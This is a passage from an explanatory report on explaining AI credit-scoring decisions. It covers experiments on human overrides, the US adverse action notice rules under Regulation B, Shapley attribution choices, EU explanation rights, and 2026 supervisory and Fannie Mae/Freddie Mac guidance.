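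In a further, exploratory analysis, counterfactuals did improve accuracy. Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow the AI when it was right, but the coefficients suggest that most of the gain came when the AI was wrong. Counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong, and their estimated effect was close to zero when it was right. Participants still rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than explanations based on features. A lender that chose its explanations by asking users which they understood best might have picked the less useful kind.

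Dikmen and Burns (2022) also found, in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, that trust can change without a change in performance. Non-experts invested in a simulated peer-to-peer lending market with help from an AI assistant, and some also received knowledge that expert decision makers had identified as relevant. These participants trusted the assistant less and relied on it less when it was wrong, but their overall investment performance did not change. Dikmen's thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists better task performance among the benefits of adding such knowledge, so the evidence on this point is mixed.

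### Loan officers who look away

People may also choose not to see an explanation. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as loan officers and allocate real loans of $10,000 from a private US lender. An AI predicted the borrowers' risk of default. According to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the work, about 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores but only about 45% chose to see an explanation.

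Participants whose bonuses depended on repayment were more eager to see the predictions but more likely to avoid the explanations. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanations than participants with neutral pay. The gap nearly disappeared when the explanations could not involve race or gender, which suggests that participants were avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than information in general.

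In Chan's experiment, participants who saw explanations were more likely to override the AI's profitable recommendation if the explanation showed that the AI had penalized a borrower for being non-White or female. This is the clearest experimental evidence that loan decisions can depend on an attribution as well as on the score. A wrong explanation could therefore prompt an override by falsely attributing part of the score to race, or prevent one by falsely assigning race zero effect, although Chan did not test wrong explanations.

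In a second experiment, an AI had labeled a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants learned that the borrower had spent those years studying full time for a professional certificate. This made an explanation more valuable, because it could show whether the AI had mistaken study for unemployment, but the amount participants would pay for one fell by 25.6%. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers explained this reasoning to them.

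An underwriter can correct a model in a situation like this, but only if the explanation is right. If the explanation wrongly attributed the model's warning to the employment gap, an underwriter who knew about the certificate would dismiss the warning even though something else had caused it.

### Field studies of human overrides

Several field studies have found that people can improve on a lending model's decisions. Costello, Down and Mehta ran a randomized experiment with 428 lenders who used a machine-generated credit score, which some of them could adjust with a slider. Their discretion slightly improved the recommendations, according to *Rise of the Machines*, a presentation on automated lending. *Second Opinions* studied borrowers whom LendingClub randomly selected for human verification. These borrowers paid higher interest rates than unreviewed borrowers with identical credit profiles,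 and the reviewers' adjustments helped predict default beyond the AI's own prediction.

Human judgment sometimes adds little. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied loans to small businesses and found that loan officers added more profit when they collected information missing from the data, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. They had to estimate the profit the AI's recommendations would have made, since nobody can observe the outcome of a loan never granted on those terms.

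Two experiments varied whether evaluators could see the model's reasoning. In one of them, reported in *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025), evaluators at a large Asian microloan company assessed applications with an algorithm. Neither extra information about the applicants nor explanations of the algorithm helped by itself. When evaluators had both, the default rate was significantly lower than with the algorithm alone, and the gap between men and women shrank. Lu and Zhang think the combination made evaluators reconsider the case and notice facts that the algorithm had not accounted for.

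*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) also varied the amount of information and whether the algorithm's reasons were disclosed. Joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone. Evaluators were most likely to disagree at the right time when the algorithm seemed to contradict itself. Lu said in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), that showing the reasons made overrides more selective but not much more frequent. The lender rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, but too much disagreement made decisions worse.

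These results are encouraging for lenders that explain their models to staff, but they also show how a wrong explanation could do damage. An evaluator who sees an apparent contradiction cannot easily tell whether it comes from the model or from the explanation. The explanation for Nora's prediction listed her above-average savings as the main reason for her high risk. That looks like a contradiction that justifies an override, but the model was right and only the explanation was wrong.

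### Evidence of harm to mortgage borrowers

No published study appears to have measured harm to real mortgage borrowers from a wrong attribution. Aas and colleagues warned of wrong actions but did not observe what anyone did with their explanations. The microloan experiments involved real lending, but they compared evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons with evaluators who did not, rather than correct reasons with wrong ones. The loans were also small, so the evaluators may have had less time and fewer documents than a mortgage underwriter.

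Deliberately giving refused applicants wrong reasons would be unethical, but a lender that discovered an error like the swapped labels could compare applicants refused shortly before the correction with similar applicants refused shortly after it. If the cut-off and the model had stayed the same, differences in how many people reapplied, what they had changed and how many were approved would be evidence of how the wrong explanations had harmed applicants. Those who gave up or went to another lender would be harder to trace, and they might include some of the people harmed most.

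## What the law requires lenders to tell borrowers

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1974 US law against discrimination in lending, entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the decision, which the lender gives in an adverse action notice. If Nora's lender were in the United States, its notice could violate federal rules even though the model had scored her correctly. With the labels swapped, the notice would list savings, which counted in her favor, and omit card debt, the main reason for her high score. European Union law instead mainly lets people ask how an automated decision about them was made.

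### The adverse action notice

Regulation B contains the detailed rules under the Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, maintains it and publishes an official commentary on how to comply. Section 1002.9 gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the two options for a lender that refuses an application. The lender can state its specific reasons in the notice, or it can tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. If the applicant asks, the lender must supply the reasons within 30 days.

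The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or tell applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score. Nora's lender therefore has to do more than tell her that her 12% probability of default was above its 10% cut-off. It has to identify the features that led to the 12%, which for a complicated model requires an attribution method or something like one.

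The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that refuses someone because of a scoring system may list only factors that the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. It must disclose the real reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to credit risk. The commentary does not require a specific number of reasons, but it advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

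A notice can meet these rules and still give the applicant very little information. The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so "length of residence" is acceptable in place of "too short a period of residence". Nora's notice could list only "card debt" and "loan-to-value ratio", without mentioning that $4,000 less card debt would have been enough for approval. Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons that Barocas and colleagues discuss, but not counterfactuals.

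Regulation B also excuses a mechanical, electronic or clerical error in a notice if the lender shows that it was unintentional and happened despite reasonable procedures for avoiding such errors. The lender must correct the error as soon as possible after discovering it. Swapped labels could qualify, but a lender might struggle to show that its procedures were reasonable if it never tested the labels by raising the card debt in a few records and running the model again. Choosing an unsuitable attribution method would be harder to excuse, because errors of legal judgment do not count as inadvertent.

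### Choosing the principal reasons

The commentary does not require any one method for selecting reasons from a scoring system, but it describes two that are acceptable. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average score for that factor. The average can be taken over applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, or over all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

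For a points scorecard, these methods give the same ranking as marginal Shapley values. Let $s_j(x_j)$ be the points that the scorecard gives an applicant for feature $j$, with more points meaning less risk. The shortfall on that feature is

$$d_j=\mathbb{E}[s_j(X_j)]-s_j(x_j)$$

where the average runs over the comparison population. The points are the terms of the log-odds, rescaled and with the sign reversed, so $s_j=a_j-c\,f_j$, where $f_j$ is the feature's term in the log-odds of default and $c$ is the same positive number for every feature. Substituting this gives

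$$d_j=c\,\bigl(f_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]\bigr)=c\,\phi_j^{\text{marg}}$$

The feature with the largest shortfall is also the one with the largest marginal Shapley value in log-odds, so lenders were in effect using marginal Shapley values to write refusal letters before anyone called them that.

Comparisons with the two acceptable populations can still produce different reasons. In an earlier example, the main reason for an applicant's high score was the loan-to-value ratio when the applicant was compared with all applicants, but card use when the comparison was with applicants near the cut-off. The commentary allows both comparisons, provided the applicants near the cut-off narrowly passed. Missed payments ranked first when the comparison was with approved applicants in general. The commentary doesn't name that population, so a lender using it would have to show that the results were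 substantially similar.

If the model had only three features, the lender could list all of them, and the order would hardly matter. The Norwegian model has 28, so the comparison population could determine which four the applicant sees. Two lenders could therefore use the same model, refuse the same person and lawfully give different reasons because they chose different comparison populations.

Boosted trees are harder to fit into this framework. Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, as in a scorecard. In a boosted-tree model, the effect of the loan-to-value ratio may depend on the overdrafts, so there is no separate score to compare with an average. A Shapley value can replace that score, but the lender can't check whether the results are substantially similar to those of a named method, because neither method is defined for such a model. Regulation B also has no rule for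 dividing an effect that two features produce only together, like the 4 points that the ratio and the overdrafts shared in the first worked example.

Even so, the wording rules out some practices. Two of the tools that Blattner and colleagues tested ignore the sign of an attribution, so they can select a feature on which the applicant did better than average, which neither of the commentary's methods could do.

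### Marginal and conditional values under the commentary

Conditional Shapley values can conflict with the rule that a notice may list only factors the system scored. In an earlier example, they attributed 40% of a borrower's excess risk to overdrafts, although the model did not use them. A lender that listed overdrafts in the notice would be citing a factor that had no effect on the score.

Deleting unused features from the list before choosing the top four would not solve the problem for features that the model does use. In the example with income and loan size, the borrower's high income had a positive conditional value even though it lowered the model's predicted risk. A lender that relied on that value could list "income" as a reason for refusal. The applicant would assume that the income was too low, and the lender would not have to correct that impression, because a notice need not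 explain how a factor counted.

Under the commentary's second method, income could not be a reason in this case, because the borrower's points for income were above the average for all applicants. The conditional method can therefore fail to give similar results even on a simple scorecard.

Conditional values may also cause a notice to omit a principal reason for the decision. If a feature on which the model relies heavily drops to fifth place because some of its contribution is attributed to correlated features, a notice with four reasons would leave it out.

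Marginal Shapley values fit the legal text better because they give no credit to features that the model ignores. But they can depend on the model's output for applicants who could not exist, and a lender would find it hard to defend a reason that reached the top four only because of those outputs.

A lender can sometimes avoid this choice by grouping features. Income and loan size had a joint value of 0.5 under both methods. A standard reason in US notices, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", combines these two features. For that borrower, it would be more accurate than "income" and more informative than "loan size".

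### Standard phrases and reported reasons

Most lenders map each model feature to a reason code, a standard phrase that the software can print in the notice of refusal. The CFPB publishes sample notices with Regulation B, and the first has a checklist of more than twenty reasons, with a space for any others. The listed reasons include an incomplete application, too few credit references, short employment, delinquent credit obligations and insufficient collateral.

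When several features share a code, the lender has to combine their attributions. If it ranks the features individually before converting them to phrases, a reason spread over many features, such as low savings, might miss the top four. The same reason could lead the list if the lender adds up the attributions for each code before ranking. The commentary's ban on excluding a principal reason favors adding before ranking.

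The lender also has to choose between the summed group value and the group Shapley value. Splitting a record into more columns can change the summed value, so a change in how the lender stores its data could change the stated reason without changing the score.

Mortgage lenders report reasons to the government as well. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most of them must record up to four reasons for each refusal. The categories are much broader than the phrases in a notice:

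- debt-to-income ratio
- employment history
- credit history
- collateral
- insufficient cash for the deposit or closing costs
- unverifiable information
- an incomplete application
- refusal of mortgage insurance
- other

These categories are suitable for statistics but not always specific enough for borrowers. In the commentary's example, if a lender refuses an applicant because their credit record shows delinquent obligations, the notice must mention them, so "credit history" alone would probably be too vague.

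An attribution error could affect both documents. Nora's lender might report insufficient cash when the correct explanation of her score might have led it to report her debt-to-income ratio and collateral. One such mistake would not matter much to anyone but Nora. But if the software made it for every applicant, researchers who used the data to compare refusals between lenders or racial groups would draw wrong conclusions.

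### Refusals that the score does not explain

A correct Shapley explanation of the default model can still give the wrong reason for a refusal, because the refusal may not have been based on the model's score. Many lenders combine a score with fixed rules and an underwriter's judgment. The commentary requires the reasons to come from the part of the process that the applicant failed.

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
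|---|---|
| The score was too low | Factors scored by the model |
| The score passed, but the underwriter refused | Factors the underwriter reviewed |
| The score fell in a gray band, and the underwriter then refused | Both |
| A fixed rule required refusal | The factor in that rule |

In the second case, the features with the largest Shapley values are irrelevant unless the underwriter also relied on them. In the third, the lender has to combine Shapley values with the underwriter's reasons. The commentary still advises listing no more than four reasons in total, but it gives no method for weighing the two kinds against each other.

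The rule for automatic refusals comes close to the logical definition of relevance that Huang and Marques-Silva use. Suppose a lender refuses everyone in arrears, and one such applicant has a predicted 12% probability of default, mostly because of card debt. The notice must name the arrears, since they were enough for refusal whatever the model predicted. Attributions for the 12% would point to the card debt, but paying it off would not get the applicant a loan.

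Missing data can cause a similar mistake. If a lender has enough information to decide and refuses an incomplete application, it is not allowed to give "incomplete application" as the reason. In Scott's study of UK mortgages, those with no number of bedrooms recorded had much higher arrears. If a US lender's model had learned such a pattern, the missing entry might be the factor the model scored. The lender would then have to describe that factor specifically, and might reconsider using it.

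Loan servicing mostly falls outside these rules. Regulation B generally does not treat action taken because an account is delinquent as adverse action, so a servicer that offered Nora the wrong kind of help would not owe her a notice under section 1002.9. Separate mortgage-servicing rules govern refusals to change a loan's terms. Some states are extending their AI rules to servicing. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that Colorado's Department of Law has expressly included loan servicing and debt collection in its definition of financial services.

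### Credit reports and key factors

A second US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender to tell an applicant when it bases a refusal partly on information from a credit report. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

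A lender can't simply copy the key factors into its list of reasons, because under the CFPB commentary, disclosing them does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The key factors explain the credit score, which another company calculates from the credit file, while the principal reasons explain the lender's own decision, for which the score may be only one of many inputs. For example, a high loan-to-value ratio could be the main reason for refusing a mortgage, but it can't be a key factor because the credit file does not record the property's value.

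The lists can also overlap confusingly. If the lender's model takes the credit score as a feature, a Shapley explanation may attribute most of the risk to the score without showing what lowered it. Pratama and Tseng found something similar when a loan grade absorbed the effect of an earlier default. "Credit score" would accurately name the feature the model used, but an applicant whose score was low because of one overdue account would have to learn that from the key factors.

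When a lender uses newer kinds of data, an applicant's rights can depend on how the lender obtained them. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of an applicant refused after a lender reviews their rental history. If the record came from a consumer reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the applicant see and dispute it. If it came from the applicant's own bank statements, that law may give no such right, although Regulation B would still require the lender to name rent payments if they were a principal reason for the refusal. The article also covers a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices.

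### Guidance that the CFPB withdrew

CFPB Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022 and in place for three years, addressed lenders whose algorithms were too opaque for them to identify why they had refused credit. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, the bureau held that these lenders still had to give specific reasons, and that a lender unable to do so could not lawfully use the model for such decisions.

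In a footnote to the circular that is particularly relevant to Shapley values, the bureau acknowledged that some lenders explain a model's output after the fact with methods that approximate the model. These lenders still had to be able to validate the approximation, which the bureau warned might be impossible for less interpretable models. The fidelity tests of Blattner and colleagues are a partial attempt at such validation.

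In Circular 2023-03, from September 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to pick the closest phrase on the sample notices' checklist if it did not accurately describe the real reason. If a lender refused someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. Mitchell Sandler's *Monthly Fintech 5 Newsletter* (2025) lists the first among the guidance the bureau rescinded, and the CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* puts the total at nearly 70 documents. The withdrawal did not change the Act, Regulation B or the official commentary, so a lender must still give specific and accurate reasons whatever model it uses. But lenders lost the bureau's published view of how this duty applies to explanations that only approximate a model.

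*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade article by the head of a risk-management company, claims that the bureau has since replaced this guidance. It describes a "Circular 2026-03", dated 5 May 2026, which supposedly confirms that lenders remain responsible for giving accurate reasons when they use machine learning, but it does not link to the circular.

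The existence of this circular is unconfirmed. The CFPB's list of its publications, *Recent updates*, does not include it. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) recorded a different CFPB document on 5 May in its weekly digest of consumer finance news, but no circular. Ncontracts' *July 2026 Regulatory Update* (2026) covers several pieces of new CFPB guidance, but none on adverse action notices.

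The circular could still be real, since the bureau's list may not include circulars, and Ncontracts reports that the CFPB began removing thousands of pages from its website that same month. But Liput's description closely resembles the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, so a mix-up seems quite possible. A lender would be wiser to rely on the regulation and commentary, which impose the same basic duty.

### Changes to Regulation B in 2026

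The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026 but left the rules on notices unchanged, so section 1002.9 still requires lenders to give specific reasons. The CFPB's summary page, *12 CFR Part 1002*, and *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, list the same three changes. The amendments remove liability for disparate impact, narrow the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restrict credit programs designed for particular groups. The CFPB has also said that checking adverse action notices is part of its work on "debanking", the practice of denying people financial services for improper reasons.

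Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others without an adequate justification. Before the change, a lender could violate Regulation B through disparate impact even if it did not intend to discriminate. The CFPB now holds that the Act does not authorize such claims because the bureau found no language about effects in the Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that the rule destroys the bureau's ability to enforce fair lending.

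Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes that this includes the deliberate use of proxies. Under the old rule, it could be enough for an investigator to show that a feature produced an unjustified disparity, but now the investigator has to ask whether the lender used the feature as a stand-in for race or sex. Conditional values can help find a hidden proxy, as in the census experiment of Frye and colleagues, but no Shapley value can show what a lender intended.

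The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026 and are being challenged in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) lists three other plaintiffs, including SolasAI, one of the companies whose explanation tools Blattner and colleagues tested. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The last written arguments are due on 12 January 2027, so lenders will have to follow the amended regulation for some time.

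Mortgage lenders must also follow the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims in 2015. But federal enforcement is moving away from such claims under this act too. Craig Trainor, a senior official at the US housing department, indicated in May 2026 that the department would concentrate on intentional discrimination, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.

### The European right to an explanation

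Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about how organizations use their personal data. If a lender makes fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, which Article 22 restricts, applicants can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the GDPR does not require lenders to send every refused applicant a list of reasons. When Article 22 allows such a decision, for example because the applicant has consented to it, the applicant can usually demand human review and contest the result.

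On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21) that calculating a person's probability of repayment is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The ruling closed much of a gap in which the agency could argue that it only calculated a score, while the lender could argue that its own staff made the decision. Similar reasoning may apply to a lender that builds its own model if its underwriters nearly always follow the score.

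A later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), dealt with what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she failed an automated credit assessment. On 27 February 2025, the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

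The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The lender could tell Nora, for example, that it would have accepted her with $12,000 of card debt instead of $16,000.

Shapley values alone would probably fall short of this standard. Nora cannot tell from an attribution of 6 percentage points to card debt how much less debt would have changed the decision, and Bilodeau and colleagues showed that attributions may not even reveal which direction of change would help. Attributions also leave out the cut-off, which is part of the procedure that led to the refusal. To contest the decision, she needs to know which facts the lender used so that she can check them. The warning by Bauer and colleagues about overloading consumers also applies.

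A lender could reply that the court did not prescribe or rule out any technique. Attributions can help it select the few facts worth mentioning out of hundreds, and it can then describe them in plain language and add a tested counterfactual. This reply is convincing if the lender does that extra work and the attributions match what the model did. Conditional values that credit an overdraft record the model did not use would not describe principles "actually applied", so the European test, like Regulation B, seems to favor marginal values for explaining a single refusal.

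Lenders sometimes object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the judgment, a lender that believes the information is protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant can see. A national law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved.

### European rules for mortgages and AI

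The EU's law on home loans, the Mortgage Credit Directive of 2014, adds little. A lender that rejects an application must tell the consumer without delay and, where relevant, disclose that the decision relied on automated processing. If the rejection was based on a credit database check, the lender must also give the result and name the database. The directive does not require a list of principal reasons like the one in a US notice.

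The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision. This right is stronger than the one under the GDPR, but the directive excludes loans secured on a home, so people refused a mortgage have to rely on the GDPR.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers both kinds of borrower. It classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk and requires their developers to give lenders enough information to interpret the output and use it properly. Under Article 86, people can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to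 their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86, unlike the GDPR right, also covers decisions that are only partly automated, which matters for mortgages because an underwriter often makes the final decision. If the underwriter's part was one of the main elements of the decision, the explanation would have to cover it too. The US rule for lenders that combine a score with human judgment is similar. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

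The Act originally required these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk rules for systems such as credit scoring until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it depends on their definition of a high-risk system, so borrowers probably can't rely on it before that date either.

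## What supervisors, mortgage buyers and lenders require of explanations

US law requires lenders to give accurate reasons for refusing credit but lets them decide how to find those reasons. Bank supervisors and mortgage buyers could narrow that choice, but their recent documents contain little about explanations. The reasons a borrower sees therefore depend mainly on the lender's own procedures.

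### Model risk guidance for US banks

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued new guidance on managing model risk, replacing a text from 2011. The Federal Reserve numbers it SR 26-2, and the OCC numbers it Bulletin 2026-13. The guidance applies to traditional statistical models and to AI models such as boosted trees, but not to generative AI or to agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. It therefore covers a bank's default model but not a language model that turns the attributions into a letter. In the loan case that Pratama and Tseng audited, the errors arose at the language-model stage.

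The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* discusses explainability only once, in a passage about checking that a model's design is sound. It suggests that for some models, "interpretability measures" or a comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the underlying theory. A bank could use Shapley values this way, but the guidance does not name a method or explain how to check one. Its other main test, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what later happened. This can show that a predicted default risk of 12% was too high, but it cannot check the Shapley values for that prediction, because no later event shows how much each input contributed to it.

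The definition of model risk has also become narrower. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) quotes the 2011 version, which covered adverse consequences of decisions based on wrong or misused "model outputs and reports". The new version covers only adverse financial consequences and mentions only decisions based on model output. An explanation could have counted as a report under the old wording, but a bank might now decide that wrong explanations are a legal problem rather than a model risk, and not have its model validators check them.

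According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

When the OCC withdrew the 2011 guidance, it also withdrew three other documents, including its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models and its handbook booklet on model risk. Chen, Chen and Ye had relied on the OCC's handbook to argue that worse arrears should not lower the risk attributed to arrears. The principle they drew on, conceptual soundness, remains in the new text. The three supervisors also plan to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, so more specific guidance may follow.

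In its 2023 supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority tells banks to grade their models by importance and complexity. Banks may count poor explainability toward the complexity of newer kinds of model. A model that is hard to explain can therefore attract closer scrutiny, but the grading does not test whether the explanations are right.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

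The OCC published a separate framework for its examiners, the staff who inspect banks, on 4 November 2026. *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), or Bulletin 2026-54, takes its title from a recent executive order's term for AI. The OCC defines the term to include everything that US law already called artificial intelligence, so it doesn't imply a machine smarter than people.

The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses. But according to a footnote, the April guidance already applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and the new framework applies more to generative and agentic ones. Examiners would be more likely to use the framework for a chatbot that discusses refusals with applicants than for a boosted-tree default model.

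According to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of nine factors that a bank may consider when it grades the risk of a particular use. The part on compliance warns that AI's opacity may make an outcome harder to explain, and adds that the bank's legal duties remain the same. The framework doesn't bind banks, and Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC doesn't expect them to assess themselves against it.

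Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the framework later that month. Its main objection, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), is that the framework fails to address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. Better Markets also objects that the framework omits the ultimate responsibility of boards and senior managers and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. In a broader report the week before, the nonprofit had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models.

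When it published the framework, the OCC explained that it wants to treat new and old technology alike and to encourage innovation as well as safety. In its view, AI adds to existing risks, such as credit and compliance risk, so banks can manage it within the systems they already have. The OCC intends to update the framework regularly.

The complaint about inconsistency has some basis, because the OCC says banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk, while Morrison Foerster's summary says the board and senior managers might establish one. The case for demanding a guaranteed explanation is weaker, because Regulation B already entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons, whatever technology the lender uses. Independent audits would add more, since neither the April guidance nor the framework gives examiners a way to check whether those reasons match the model.

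### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Many US mortgage lenders are not banks, so the bank supervisors' guidance does not apply to them. But both banks and nonbanks sell loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which set conditions by contract. Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* says that a lender's ability to sell its loans now depends directly on how it governs its AI.

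Freddie Mac's *Selling Updates* (2025) announced a governance framework for AI and machine learning that took effect on 3 March 2026. ABA Banking Journal's *Freddie Mac issues guidelines for AI use by mortgage companies* (2025) lists the framework's stated aims as transparency, accountability and "ethical stewardship". Fannie Mae followed on 8 April with *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a letter to lenders that took effect on 6 August.

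National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae AI Governance Deadline Arrives Aug. 6* (2026) explains that Fannie Mae's rules cover AI that vendors and subcontractors run for the lender. The rules also cover the servicing of existing loans, where Regulation B rarely requires a notice. If a servicer's software mislabeled Nora's card debt as savings, the servicer might not have to give her an explanation, but Fannie Mae could still ask how the servicer controls the software.

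Orrick's *Fannie Mae issues AI and machine learning governance framework* (2026) says that lenders must have transparent AI policies and communicate them to the appropriate staff. This transparency requirement applies to the policies, not the predictions, and sets no standard for attributions, so a lender could meet it and still send out wrong reasons. However, the lender must also comply with applicable law, so an inaccurate notice could breach its contract with Fannie Mae as well as Regulation B.

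Financial liability may motivate lenders more than the policies do. KPMG's *GSE Guidance on AI* singles out a clause that makes the lender indemnify the mortgage buyer for all losses arising from the lender's AI. If borrowers won a claim over being given wrong reasons and the buyer bore some of the cost, the lender would presumably have to reimburse the buyer.

The Federal Housing Finance Agency regulates the two companies. Its Advisory Bulletin AB 2022-02 sets out how they should manage their own AI risk. Its topics include explainability, bias and changes in a model's performance over time. National Mortgage Professional's *AI Governance in Mortgage Banking* says this approach is now spreading to the lenders that sell them mortgages.

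### Choosing a comparison and computing attributions

Since none of these documents prescribes a procedure, lenders have developed their own. FinRegLab based its April 2026 framework on discussions with large banks in a working group under an OCC program. The framework describes in unusual detail how a lender gets from a score to a refusal notice, though it covers consumer credit in general and the banks do not necessarily endorse every technique in it.

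The lender first chooses a comparison population. By default, many SHAP programs use a random sample of the training data. FinRegLab reports that many lenders replace this sample with approved applicants, while others use everyone who applied. A lender that forgets to change the default will still get plausible reasons, but they will be based on a comparison with the training sample instead of the population it meant to use.

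Some lenders instead measure how far the applicant falls below the highest score the model can give. Their results do not change when the lender moves its cut-off. But this method favors features on which almost nobody gets full marks. Take the earlier invented model, which adds 0.04 to the log-odds for each point of the loan-to-value ratio, 0.02 for each percentage point of card credit used and 0.5 for each missed payment. Suppose that the best possible applicant has a ratio of 10%, no card debt and no missed payments. A refused applicant has a ratio of 70%, the average for all applicants, has used 70% of the available card credit and has missed two payments:

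| Compared with | Loan-to-value ratio | Card credit used | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The highest possible score | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The second row lists the loan-to-value ratio as the main reason, although this applicant's ratio is exactly average. The lender would struggle to show that this result is substantially similar to the result of a method named in the official commentary.

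Next, the lender computes the attributions. For XGBoost models, FinRegLab says that lenders often use the marginal version of TreeSHAP, which suits the rule that a notice may list only factors the system scored. For neural networks they tend to use a method called Integrated Gradients:

$$\phi_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the applicant and $x'$ is a reference applicant. The method moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and adds up how much each feature changes the prediction along the way. It needs a smooth model. The predictions of boosted trees change in steps, so their slope is zero almost everywhere and the method would give every feature a score of zero.

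Nair and colleagues at Wells Fargo, in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), also use a single reference. This is the procedure that Shanklin and colleagues later examined. Its contribution function fills in the unknown features from one reference profile $x^*$:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x^*_{\bar S})$$

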